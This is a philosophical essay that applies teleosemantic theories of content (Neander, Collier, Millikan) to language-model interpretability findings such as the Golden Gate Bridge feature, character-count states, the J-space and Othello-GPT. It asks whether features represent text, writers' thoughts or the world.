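For CDAT to apply, Haiku's early layers must have the function of producing the count states as analogs of character counts. If training gives functions, they plausibly have this one, because fixed-width text is common in training data, keeping count helps predict line breaks, and removing the states does little harm elsewhere. Each point on the curve would then represent its corresponding count, and the state at "called" would mean something like "about 42 characters so far".

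The interpolation problem, which concerns values that never occurred during selection, hardly arises here, because a model processing an 80-character line passes through many of the smaller counts. A similar problem would arise for a line of 5,000 characters. A more serious weakness is that the interventions show what the states do in the finished model, not why training produced them. CDAT also presupposes that the states are sensory-perceptual, so the fact that it assigns them a sensible content does not help show that they are.

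Gurnee and colleagues are sympathetic to that assumption. Researchers often say that a model's early layers "detokenize" the input, meaning that they assemble tokens into words. Gurnee and colleagues find it more evocative to call this perception, and they compare it with low-level processing in vision models. Their experiments do not depend on this description.

### Words and concepts

States that assemble words are better examples of constancy than the count is. Guy Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that language models combine the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word at its last piece. The models do this even when the word contains a typo or is split arbitrarily, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The tokens for "ca" and "ts" have nothing obvious in common with the token for "cats", so the model has to go beyond the input to identify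 the same word in both cases.

But nobody has shown that these states are analogs of words as the count states are of counts. Block's requirement would probably exclude them, though on CT one of them could still have the content "the word 'cats' is here". These states are also hard to separate from the meanings of the words. When Kaplan and colleagues fed the combined representation of an unfamiliar word back into a model as input, the model could treat it as the complete word. So a state that looks like the perception of the word "cats" may already include what the model has learned about cats.

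The bridge feature shows even greater constancy, because it responds not only across languages and to pictures but also to descriptions that never name the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature is analogous to a concept, because it brings very different presentations of one thing under a single state, which they call "same-tracking", after Millikan. So constancy alone cannot distinguish percepts from concepts, which is unsurprising because Burge used it to separate perception from something simpler. The feature seems to have the kind of constancy that concepts have, but it also seems to lack the format that Block expects of perception, since no one has shown that differences in its activity mirror differences among bridges.

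### Verbalizable representations

A way of sorting states that did not start from a theory of perception would be useful here. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, may come close to one. They looked for states that a model is ready to put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activation at one position would affect the final activations at that position and later ones, averaged over positions and a thousand passages:

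$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the table that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. The researchers call the set of activations they can build from a few of these directions the J-space. It typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

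States in the J-space behave rather like concepts. When the model processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When the model processes a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appear in the J-space, and replacing them with "long" and "longer" changes the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

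In another experiment, the researchers made the same exchange in prompts containing different questions about one item. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This is close to what Evans's constraint requires, since one representation combines with many others. The exchange was less reliable across a wider range of items. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

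They also adapted the character-counting task, using 11 passages. In one example, the model continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right place. No number words appeared in the J-space, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked for the length of a line, number words appeared and the model answered "46". The swap changed this answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

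This somewhat supports calling the count nonconceptual. While the model is only breaking lines, the count seems to have one use, like the firing of the toad's T5-2 cells. It becomes available for other uses only when a question requires it. The evidence is also independent of Block's and Burge's criteria, because the researchers defined the J-space by its effects on the text the model produces.

But states outside the J-space need not be perceptual. After the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The same exchange changed its answer about a famous author in the passage's language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Writing fluent Spanish requires a good deal of grammar and vocabulary, and bypassing the J-space does not make it perception. After the researchers suppressed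 much of the J-space's content, the model also answered multiple-choice questions and classified the sentiment of a text about as well as before. Some of this processing looks more like habitual thought than like perception.

Being in the J-space doesn't make a state conceptual either. People can report what they see, and a conscious perception can be available for many purposes and still be a perception. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe their division as one of access, and compare the line-breaking result with blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they deny seeing. Blindsight and ordinary sight both involve visual information, and differ in whether people can report it. Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of conscious access in the brain inspired much of Gurnee and colleagues' study, likewise describe the J-space as "reportable" in *Does Claude possess a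 conscious global workspace?* (2026).

The method would be most useful here in the early layers, since Haiku begins to build its count in the first two. But in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-space contains almost nothing interpretable. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say this could reflect the model itself or a limitation of their method, which relates every layer to the final one. The method also has directions only for concepts expressed by a single token, and the researchers suggest that the model's working representation of small numbers may not match the directions for number words.

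One of their experiments on the early layers does not depend on $J_\ell$. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$, and followed the result through the network. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly as $\alpha$ increased. From a little over a third of the way through, it stayed close to what one country or the other would have produced, and switched sharply between them. This is better evidence that the later states are categorical than that the early ones have the function of being analogs, so it does not establish a shift from graded perception to categorical thought. Real text never contains a mixture of two tokens, so training could not have selected the early layers for responding to mixtures, and their smooth response could simply mean that they had not done much to the input yet.

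The J-space is therefore more useful for identifying states that act like concepts than for showing that other states are percepts. It gives another reason to classify the bridge feature as conceptual. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence, "bridge" appeared in the J-space as the model wrote. The instruction was still in the model's input, so the state was not independent of every stimulus. But the model was representing a bridge while writing about something else, which is easier to understand as thinking of the bridge than as perceiving it.

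## If tokens are the stimulus, what do the features represent?

The bridge feature looks more like a concept than a percept, and CT does not apply to concepts. But if tokens are the stimulus, the layers below the feature form a sensory-perceptual system, and training gives this system functions, then under CT the feature represents whatever those layers have the function of responding to by producing it.

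*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a hypothesis that the feature corresponds to a concept of the bridge. Researchers formed this hypothesis after Claude began talking obsessively about the bridge. That behaviour bears only indirectly on CT, because it shows what the feature causes, while CT concerns what causes the feature. A response function requires some useful effect, because training would otherwise have had nothing to select, but that effect does not determine the content.

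There are five main candidates for the content:

1. a particular string of tokens, such as the ones that spell "Golden Gate Bridge"
2. any mention of the bridge, in any wording or language
3. a fact about which words occur together
4. the writer's belief about the bridge
5. the bridge

For each kind, we can ask whether its instances cause the feature to activate, and whether they do so because they belong to that kind. If both answers are yes, CT still requires that training selected the earlier layers for responding in this way.

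### Strings and mentions

The English name of the bridge causes the feature to activate. Collier tests whether a cause works in virtue of some property by asking what would have happened without that property. A millipede of any colour would make the toad's T5-2 cells fire, so colour is irrelevant to them. Similarly, the Chinese and Greek sentences about the bridge activated the feature strongly, even though Templeton and colleagues had removed any bracketed English from them. Since the feature activates without the English name, its content under CT is not "the string 'Golden Gate Bridge' is here".

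A string may also activate a feature in one context but not in another. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a computer program, but not on the same misspelling in an English request for directions. Another is active on the function name "bar" when the program defines "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when "bar" multiplies them. It is also active when "bar" only calls another function that adds. CT handles both features fairly well, because whether a program contains an error, or a function that adds, is a fact about the text the model has received.

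In a sense, every feature represents the disjunction of all the token sequences that activate it, since the sequence determines the activation. But if that were the bridge feature's content, every activation would be correct, which is the disjunction problem again. The disjunction also fits badly with the feature's history, because training can have selected the layers only for their responses to passages that occurred in training, and the feature responds to new passages too. Its content needs to be a more general kind that covers both.

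Mentions of the bridge are one such kind. If a passage mentions the Brooklyn Bridge instead, the feature should be weakly active at most. However, whether words mention a thing depends on how someone uses them. If a program that picks words at random produces the bridge's name, arguably no one has mentioned the bridge, but the feature would still be active. So the layers respond to the kind of wording people use to mention the bridge, whether or not anyone is using it that way, much as the toad's cells respond to wormlike things whether or not they are prey. On CT, the feature's content would then be something like "bridge wording is here", which is a fact about text, though a more abstract one than the presence of a particular string.

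The experiments do not fully establish even this. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand passages that activated the feature, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (the feature cleanly picks out the activating text). The passages with strong activations all fitted the label well. But the researchers had no rigorous way to measure how reliably the feature activates when a passage mentions the bridge, and they warn that a feature may represent something narrower than its label suggests. If this feature did not activate on engineering reports about the bridge, its content under CT would have to be narrower.

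Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible explanations for the feature's weak activations on other landmarks. If the strength of an activation reflects confidence that the text is about the bridge, a weak activation on a passage about Alcatraz is more like a cautious guess than a mistake. If the activation comes from interference between features whose directions overlap, it misrepresents the passage. If the autoencoder failed to separate two directions that the model keeps apart, the fault is in the researchers' instrument, and the model may have made no error.

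*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most activations are irrelevant. This matters less for a theory based on functions, because an item can have a function it seldom performs, as with sperm, most of which never fertilise an egg. Training presumably selected the feature mainly for what it does when strongly active, since that is when it most affects the output.

### The writer and the bridge

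The writer's state of mind and the bridge are both further back in the causal chain than the tokens. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* points out that language models interact with the world only through earlier uses of language, but that people often have similarly indirect links to the things they talk about. Because an indirect cause is still a cause, distance alone doesn't rule out either one as what the feature represents.

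Collier's test is fairer if we change the candidate and let everything that depends on it change too. If the writer had been thinking of a different bridge, she would probably have written different words, and the feature would have been less active. If we instead remove the writer's belief but keep the text the same, the feature stays active, since a liar or a novelist could have written the same sentence. A good hologram would likewise keep the light the same without the cow, and the visual system would respond as before, but Neander does not conclude that vision never responds to cows.

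So the writer's thinking of the bridge passes this test. Her belief does less well, because the feature should also be active when she asks a question about the bridge or denies that it is in Los Angeles. The feature's activity seems to depend on whether she has the bridge in mind, not on what she believes about it.

The bridge passes in a weaker way. It helped cause most of what people have written about it, but most changes to it would not affect the feature. If someone painted it blue tonight, existing passages about it would activate the feature just as before, and new ones presumably would too.

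CT also gives contents of the form "there's C", which suits a toad with a worm in front of it. A feature with the content "there's the Golden Gate Bridge" would nearly always be wrong, since the bridge is seldom near the model or its user. "The bridge is under discussion" would be right much more often, but that is mostly a fact about the text. If we drop "there's" and say the feature just represents the bridge, its activations can no longer be right or wrong.

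Under the distality principle, the features could still represent the writer's thought or the bridge, if the layers have the function of responding to one of these by responding to the wording. That depends on whether training can select for anything beyond the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can.

### Can a corpus statistic be the content?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics. Such statistics help explain why the bridge feature exists. If words like "toll" and "fog" were no more common after the bridge's name than elsewhere, the feature would be less useful for prediction. But statistics of the training corpus help cause the feature to form, whereas a passage causes it to activate.

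The philosopher Fred Dretske calls these structuring and triggering causes. In the example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, while the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect. Similarly, a fall in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heating because an electrician wired the thermostat to the boiler, but the thermostat responds to the temperature, not to the electrician.

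For the bridge feature, the current passage is the triggering cause and the corpus statistics are structuring causes. The statistics shaped the weights during training, and the weights are why this passage activates this feature. Under CT, content depends on what the system has the function of responding to, so the relevant cause is the trigger. The toad has structuring causes too. If a much smaller proportion of the wormlike moving things in its ancestors' surroundings had been good to eat, selection might not have favoured snapping at them. It would be odd to conclude that the firing of T5-2 cells represents this proportion.

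Dropping the requirement of causation does not rescue the statistic. Once training has finished, the corpus no longer changes, so a statistic $K$ of the corpus has the same value on every occasion. If $R$ is the feature's activity, then

$$I(R;K) = H(K) - H(K \mid R) = 0$$

because there is no uncertainty about a constant for the activation to reduce. If we compared many models that had learned from different corpora, $K$ would vary, and the location of each model's bridge feature, or whether it had one, might tell us something about its corpus. But the information would then be in the weights and not in a single activation. Token embeddings are part of the weights, so it is easier to see how they could be about the contexts in which words appear, as Mallory argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*.

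A defender could correctly reply that words also occur together in the passage the model is processing now. "Toll", "fog" and "San Francisco" may all appear there and together trigger the feature. But this co-occurrence is just part of what makes the passage bridge wording, so the co-occurrence claim seems either to identify the wrong kind of cause or to repeat a candidate that CT already allows.

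This reply depends on CT, so a theory on which content need not trigger a state would need a separate argument. Dretske used the distinction between triggering and structuring causes for another purpose, to show that representational facts can be structuring causes of behaviour even when biological events trigger it. A structuring cause can therefore be important even though it isn't content in CT's sense.

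### The probability of what comes next

The probability of the next token, given the passage so far, varies from passage to passage, so the objection about constants doesn't apply to it. Pre-training also rewards predicting the next token.

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, ask what a model needs to keep from a sequence in order to predict the next item. (They use "embedding" for a contextual activation at the end of the sequence, not for a row of the embedding table.) Their answer is a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary $s$ for which

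$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n}))$$

Someone who knew only the summary could predict the next item as well as someone who had the whole sequence. For example, if a hidden state $z$ generates each item,

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_z p(x_{n+1} \mid z)\,p(z \mid x_{1:n})$$

The factor $p(x_{n+1} \mid z)$ is the same for every sequence, so the network can store it in its weights. The factor $p(z \mid x_{1:n})$ depends on the current sequence, so an activation has to supply it. This division matches the distinction between structuring and triggering causes quite well. On this account, the weights hold general regularities in the corpus, and an activation holds what the current text indicates about its source.

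Zhang and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial sequences and used linear probes on the activations. In one experiment with four hidden states and 64 possible tokens, the probe recovered the probabilities of the next hidden state with about 91 per cent accuracy. From the same activations, it recovered the next state on the most likely path of hidden states with only about 60 per cent accuracy.

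In another experiment, the activation at the tenth item revealed that item almost perfectly and the previous nine only roughly, but it was a good guide to their overall mean. The network seemed to have summarised the sequence instead of memorising it. In the published version, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) add that large language models encode the mixture of topics in natural text.

This helps explain why a model would have a feature for passages about a particular bridge, since the feature could be part of a useful summary. But it does not determine what the feature is about, because many different summaries are sufficient statistics, including the list of next-token probabilities and, trivially, the whole sequence. In the experiment with four hidden states, the next-token probabilities contain the same information as the probabilities of the hidden states, provided the states' token distributions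 are linearly independent, as randomly chosen ones almost always are. A probe that recovers the hidden states may therefore be picking up the next-token probabilities, and we cannot determine from the experiment which of them the activation represents.

An experiment with numbers drawn from a bell curve gives some reason to think the activations hold more than the prediction. The network's best strategy was always to predict the mean of the numbers so far, but their variance could also be read from its activations. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their account. But on a theory based on functions, the variance may be information with no function, because training cannot have selected the network for encoding it if encoding it did nothing to improve predictions.

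According to CT, the bridge feature does not represent the probability of the next token either. If people stopped mentioning tolls after naming the bridge, "toll" would become less likely in new passages, but the trained model's feature would be just as active. During training, too, the next token affected the weights only after the model had processed the passage. The probability is therefore another structuring cause, which helps explain why training preserved the feature's response.

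A feature could still represent a probability in a weaker sense. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain is talking about rain, and the number shows how likely she thinks it is. Likewise, an activation that encodes the probabilities of several hidden states might represent those states with varying confidence, without being about probability. This would fit Templeton and colleagues' suggestion that the strength of an activation expresses confidence. But on CT, the thing represented with that confidence is still the wording.

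### When causation and covariation come apart

On Collier's probabilistic alternative to CT, which he calls PT, a sensory-perceptual state has the content "there's C" if and only if its system has the function of producing the state so that it covaries with C. A state R carries information about C whenever

$$\Pr(C \mid R) \neq \Pr(C)$$

Collier takes an example from Dretske. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with geomagnetic north, which happens to be the direction of water without oxygen. Oxygen is poisonous to these bacteria. Neither the location of magnetic north nor the lack of oxygen causes the other, but selection favoured the magnets for tracking both. PT can therefore include the water in the content even though the water doesn't cause the magnets to align.

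The two versions can also assign different contents to features in text-trained models. A training corpus might contain many weather diaries that record each evening's barometer reading. After a sharp fall, the next day's entry often describes a storm. Pre-training might then produce a feature that is active on reports of a sharp fall, because the feature helps to predict the next entry. The feature covaries with storms but, as with the barometer itself, only because both depend on the drop in air pressure. On CT, the feature could be about the report or perhaps, with the distality principle, about the drop in pressure, but not about the storm. On PT, it could be about the storm if it has the function of covarying with storms.

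It is less clear whether the feature has that function. It was useful because it predicted the word "storm" in the diary, and that word appeared mostly because there had been storms. Under PT, the feature could therefore also have the content "the diary is about to mention a storm". The bridge feature could likewise be partly about the words likely to follow.

Collier accepts two contents for the toad's state, because worminess explains the visual processing and prey explains the snapping. In the diary case, the report would explain how the earlier layers produce the feature, and the coming mention of a storm would explain why the model writes "storm". The storm itself explains why the model's prediction is often true of the weather, but pre-training did not reward the model for being right about the weather. So it is not obvious that explaining the model's behaviour requires the storm as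 a third content.

PT also needs to rule out light as something the toad represents. Collier does this with Dretske's notion of channel conditions, which connect a source of information to a receiver without adding anything relevant, like the wires between a petrol tank and its gauge. What counts as relevant depends on what selection favoured. Text can't be a mere channel in pre-training, because the model has to predict the exact words. Whether the diary has "storm" or "gale" matters to the prediction, even though the weather may be the same. So PT might give features contents about the world, but it should not remove their contents about text.

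*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses a notion of information like Collier's when it argues that probes reveal information about the world in a model's internal states. A defender of CT could accept the probing results and still say they show only a correlation. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, argues that the strength of probabilistic theories is explaining why probabilistic relations matter to animals, since a cue that raises the probability of something lets an animal draw inferences it otherwise couldn't. That seems about right for the diary feature. PT explains why a state that covaries with storms might be useful, but usefulness alone does not make the state about storms.

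### How much information reaches the feature

A feature $R$ carries at least as much information about a text $Q$ as about a fact $C$ that affects the feature only through that text. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which Martinez raised against Neander, and it might seem to show that the feature represents the text rather than the fact.

For example, let $C$ be whether the bridge was closed on a certain day, with both answers equally likely. Suppose that writers report the fact correctly 90 per cent of the time and the feature matches the report 95 per cent of the time, and that errors at each step are equally likely in both directions and independent of each other. The feature matches the fact if both steps are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$. Writing $H(p)$ for the uncertainty of a two-way outcome with probabilities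 $p$ and $1-p$,

$$I(R;Q) = 1 - H(0.05) \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

$$I(R;C) = 1 - H(0.14) \approx 0.42 \text{ bits}$$

If a state were about whatever it carried most information about, this feature would be about the activations in the layer just below. Those activations determine the feature's activity completely, so it carries a full bit about them, more than it carries about the report. In the toad, the rule would similarly favour signals from the retina over worms, and in general it would shift the content of every state towards something inside the system.

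On Neander's theory, functions determine content. Selection does not always favour more information because, as Collier notes, extra information takes resources. A toad does best if its cells fire in the presence of prey often enough to make snapping worthwhile, and more accurate cells could leave it worse off if they needed much more energy. In the diary case, training might have favoured the feature for what it indicated about the weather or about the writing, and the amounts of information could be the same either way.

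The text's advantage also depends on how much of the text we consider. Suppose there are three independent reports, each correct 90 per cent of the time, and the feature always follows the majority. The feature then covaries more closely with the closure than with any single report. It is right about the closure 97.2 per cent of the time and carries about 0.82 bits about it, but it matches any one report only 91 per cent of the time and carries about 0.56 bits about that report. The data-processing inequality still holds, because the feature carries a full bit about the three reports together.

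Real writers copy one another, so their reports are rarely independent and the gain would usually be smaller. Even with independent reports, tracking the closure well would not be enough to make the feature about the closure. Following the majority might have helped the model during training because the majority was usually right about the bridge, or because later texts usually agreed with the majority. On CT, the feature could be about the closure only if training selected it for responding to the closure through the reports.

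## Can features detect the world through text?

Someone who reads that the Golden Gate Bridge is closed and drives another way has responded to the closure by responding to a report. Ruth Millikan thinks that hearing or reading about something can be a way of perceiving it. If she is right, the bridge feature might detect the bridge through text, much as a visual state detects a cow through light. Under the distality principle, when a system responds to a distant cause by responding to a nearer one, the content is the more distant cause. The feature's content could then be the bridge rather than the text.

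### Language as a medium

Millikan claimed in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) that speech is a direct medium for perceiving objects, and she returned to the claim in *Beyond Concepts* (2017). People have concepts of many things they have only heard about, often without knowing any description that fits just one thing. For example, someone may know of Richard Feynman only as "a famous physicist", which fits many people. Neither recognition by sight nor description explains why their concept is a concept of Feynman. Millikan argues that this problem disappears if people can perceive Feynman through speech about him.

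*Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?* discusses Millikan's example of rain. Rain sounds different on a roof, on snow and on water, but people hear it as rain each time. According to Millikan, it has another sound in English, "It's raining!" In each case the hearer translates a sign directly into a representation of what it is a sign of, just as early vision translates patterns of light into representations of edges. She thinks neither process involves inference. In normal conversation, she says, it is "the world that is most directly perceived through language". Metapsychology's review of another of her books, *Varieties of Meaning*, quotes the more general thesis behind this view, that people usually read conventional signs exactly as they read natural ones.

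Seeing a bridge normally tells you where it is relative to you, while a sentence about it does not. This difference may not matter much, since someone watching a football match on television sees the players without learning how far away they are. A more important difference is that a hearer can understand "It's raining" without believing it. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, but hearing "It's raining" does not make it appear to be raining to someone who disbelieves the sentence.

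Gendler (1998) makes a different objection in *Why language is not a "direct medium"*. Millikan opposes descriptionism, the view that a description determines what falls under a concept. Gendler argues that Millikan's position requires a separation between description and perception that cannot be made. Much of what people hear about an unfamiliar thing is description, such as "the orange bridge north of San Francisco". If hearing this counts as perceiving the bridge, it is hard to say why the description has no part in determining which bridge the hearer is thinking of.

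The rain example also seems to presuppose a hearer who perceives in other ways. The sound on the roof and the English sentence both lead to a representation of rain that the hearer already has. Millikan compares how children learn words for absent things to seeing a partly hidden dog. Children fill in the gap from the surrounding words, but this helps only if they can already connect some of those words to things. A person can acquire a concept entirely from language, as in the Feynman case, but that person has perceived plenty of other people. A text-trained model would have to acquire all its concepts from language alone.

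This difficulty concerns how a hearer could learn to translate words into representations of things. It does not show that perception needs a second channel once the translation is in place, since an animal with only one sense can still perceive. On a teleosemantic theory, the translation must have the right function. Millikan's view is hard to combine with Neander's here, because Millikan bases content on what the users of a representation need, whereas Neander's causal theory (CT) requires the system to have the function of responding to bridges by producing the feature.

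Human hearers arguably have such functions. A warning about a leopard helps the hearer only if there is a leopard, so selection may have favoured responding to leopards by responding to warnings. It would not have favoured the reverse, which gives the asymmetry that the distality principle needs. Neander does not extend her theory this far, and her restriction to nonconceptual states would exclude most of what people understand from speech. Someone who combines the two views has to drop that restriction and, for a language model, must also find something in training that corresponds to the leopard.

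### What training might select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) that training can give a model's states functions directed at the world. They oppose an intuition that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller encouraged in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

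Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and selection has given it the function of carrying that information. They think text-trained models meet the first condition indirectly, through the same chains of testimony that connect most people to uranium. In a later post summarising their paper, they concede that the models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend entirely on such chains.

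In a thought experiment from an earlier version of the paper, scientists fit millions of people with implants at birth that record everything they see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. This network receives sensory signals instead of words, and probably much more information about the world than a language model does. But it has never interacted with the world either, and depends on recordings of people's interactions with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from this that sensory data does not by itself make a network's states about the world.

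The selection condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task is to predict tokens, and success at that depends only on text. They call this task the model's proximate function. They argue that a model can also have an ultimate function, something it is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens, and that success at that function can depend on the world.

Their main argument relies on post-training in which raters favor accurate answers to factual questions. Internal states that help the model answer accurately then persist because they carry information about the facts. If the model later gives a false answer, it has failed to perform its ultimate function, and so it misrepresents. The model does not have to be accurate very often for its states to represent the facts. Prey animals often react when no predator is there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator,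 but their internal states still represent predators.

Accuracy is the clearest case, but developers also train models to be helpful. Instructions for fixing a dripping tap help someone only if following them stops the drip.

However, a function of the whole model is not automatically a function of the layers below the bridge feature, and teleosemantics needs functions directed at particular things, as *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* points out. The bridge feature probably formed during pre-training, when the model first learned to predict passages about the bridge. Post-training may have preserved the feature because it helped the model give true answers about the bridge. Or the feature may have survived only because nothing in post-training acted against it, in which case post-training gave it no new function.

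In a case that Coelho Mollo and Millière call Lucky Pre-Training, one model goes through both stages of training, while another goes through only pre-training but happens to end up with exactly the same parameters. The two will always give the same answers, but on a theory that derives functions from history, only the first can have functions that come from the raters' preference for accuracy. If the second model's bridge feature is also about the bridge, pre-training alone must be enough to make it so.

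They argue more tentatively that it sometimes is. People can describe the same situation in a vast number of ways. A model could memorise these descriptions, but it needs fewer parameters if it represents the situation and works out the likely wording from that. The difference grows with the number of descriptions per situation. They also cite a proof that minimising the next-token loss is equivalent to compressing the text as efficiently as possible. They say the best compression of text about a structured domain follows the causal structure that produced the text, so pre-training should favour states that track this structure.

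The structure behind most text includes a writer as well as a situation. If $x$ is the text, $b$ what the writer has in mind and $w$ the relevant fact, then roughly

$$p(x \mid b, w) = p(x \mid b)$$

because the fact affects what she writes only by affecting her. For predicting a single writer, it would be enough to track $b$. Facts become useful when there are many writers, since storing the year in which the bridge opened is more economical than storing what each writer believes about it. But a widespread mistake is just as economical to store. Suppose that 80 per cent of the passages that mention a date give the wrong one. If the model gives the wrong date a probability of $q$ and the right one $1-q$, its average loss is

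$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.8$. Pre-training therefore rewards expecting the mistake as often as people make it. It seems to select for tracking what people write, which agrees with the facts only as far as the writers do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states acquire a temporary function from examples in the prompt. For instance, if someone gives a model a few colour words with their numerical codes and asks for the next code, the right answer depends on a fact about colour. The suggestion is difficult to fit into a selected-effects theory, because the weights do not change and the model is not rewarded for its answer. They reply that this kind of processing can work like a further round of training inside the model. Even so, something would have to be retained because of what it did, and it is not clear what that would be when the model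 processes a prompt only once.

### Othello-GPT

The evidence for the argument from pre-training comes mainly from research on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT on transcripts that listed only the moves. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, and its only task was to predict the next move.

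Even so, the researchers could read the position on the board from its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions that encode whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So the model uses its information about the board to predict moves.

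*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that such models can track aspects of the world. It adds that they acquire these representations by predicting text, rather than through the action, social life or "truth-governed inquiry" that externalist theories of meaning tend to require. Teleosemantics is also externalist, but it can accept prediction as a source of functions if prediction selects for tracking the world. In Othello, prediction plausibly selects for tracking the board position. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the position determines which moves are legal next, so tracking it is an efficient way to predict them.

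For CT, it also matters whether the position causes the state. Let $b_t$ be the position after move $m_t$. Then

$$b_t = U(b_{t-1}, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} \in L(b_t)$$

where $U$ updates the board and $L$ gives the legal moves. When the model has just received $m_t$, its activations encode $b_t$. But $b_t$ did not cause any of the tokens that the model has received so far. A player put a disc on the board and someone wrote the move down, so the position and the last token are both effects of that move. The position helps to cause the next move, which the model has not received yet. This is the same structure as the barometer and the storm, except that here the correlation is perfect. The moves determine the position, so $H(b_t \mid m_1,\dots,m_t) = 0$.

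Earlier positions help to cause later moves, since a player can use a square only if the discs already on the board permit it. If a disc has kept its colour for several turns, its colour may therefore be among the causes of the transcript. But this does not apply to a disc that the last move turned over, and the model has to update its state for that square immediately. On this reading of CT, the state could represent discs that had kept their colour for a while but not discs that had just changed colour, which is an unwelcome result.

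Othello-GPT raises the same difficulty for CT as Ganson's case of visual distance. CDAT does not remove it, because CDAT also requires states to arise in response to what they represent. The natural response is to drop the causal requirement. Collier's version, which requires only covariation, can then count the current position as the content of Othello-GPT's state. So can a consumer-based theory, because the later layers predict legal moves successfully only if the position is as the state indicates.

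Alternatively, a defender of CT can treat the position as a property of the moves. People could play Othello by calling out squares, and if a program generated the transcripts, no discs need ever have existed. The position would then just be the result of applying the rules to the moves so far. The layers respond to this property, because they respond in the same way to different transcripts that lead to the same position. CT can now give the state a content, but that content is a fact about the sequence of moves the model received. It is "extra-linguistic" in the sense that the rules of Othello are not rules of grammar, but the transcript and the rules are enough to make it true.

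We therefore can't learn much about bridges from this result, because text does not determine whether a bridge is open. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that games are special because they have explicit rules and a clear standard of success. Pre-training on ordinary text, they say, presumably gives states this kind of content only in limited domains. They cite other experiments in which models carry information about the things a passage describes and the relations between those things. But a state that tracks where a character in a story has left his keys has the same ambiguity, since the story determines where the keys are.

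### Are the raters' beliefs the content?

Post-training seems to offer a way around this, because a rater can check an answer against something other than the text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that this doesn't connect the model to the world, because fine-tuning redirects the model's representations towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of its outputs. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) says that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply data and feedback, and that people can easily distort those truths.

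Suppose that raters judge answers to a yes-or-no question. If each rater is right nine times out of ten and their mistakes are independent, the true answer wins approval 90 per cent of the time and training favours it. But if six raters in ten share a misconception, the false answer wins approval 60 per cent of the time and training favours that. Toads sometimes snapped at things that only looked like prey, but they gained nothing from it, whereas a model gains by repeating its raters' shared mistakes.

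Under CT, however, a rater's belief is no better a candidate for the feature's content than a corpus statistic. The belief helped shape the weights, but it does not cause the feature to activate when someone later types a question about the bridge, so it is a structuring cause and not a trigger. The bridge is also a structuring cause insofar as it influenced the raters, but it can be a trigger too, because it is one of the causes of the user's words. The best case for saying that the feature represents the bridge therefore combines both stages. The bridge causes the words in the prompt, the words activate the feature, and post-training preserved this response because it led to answers that were true of the bridge.

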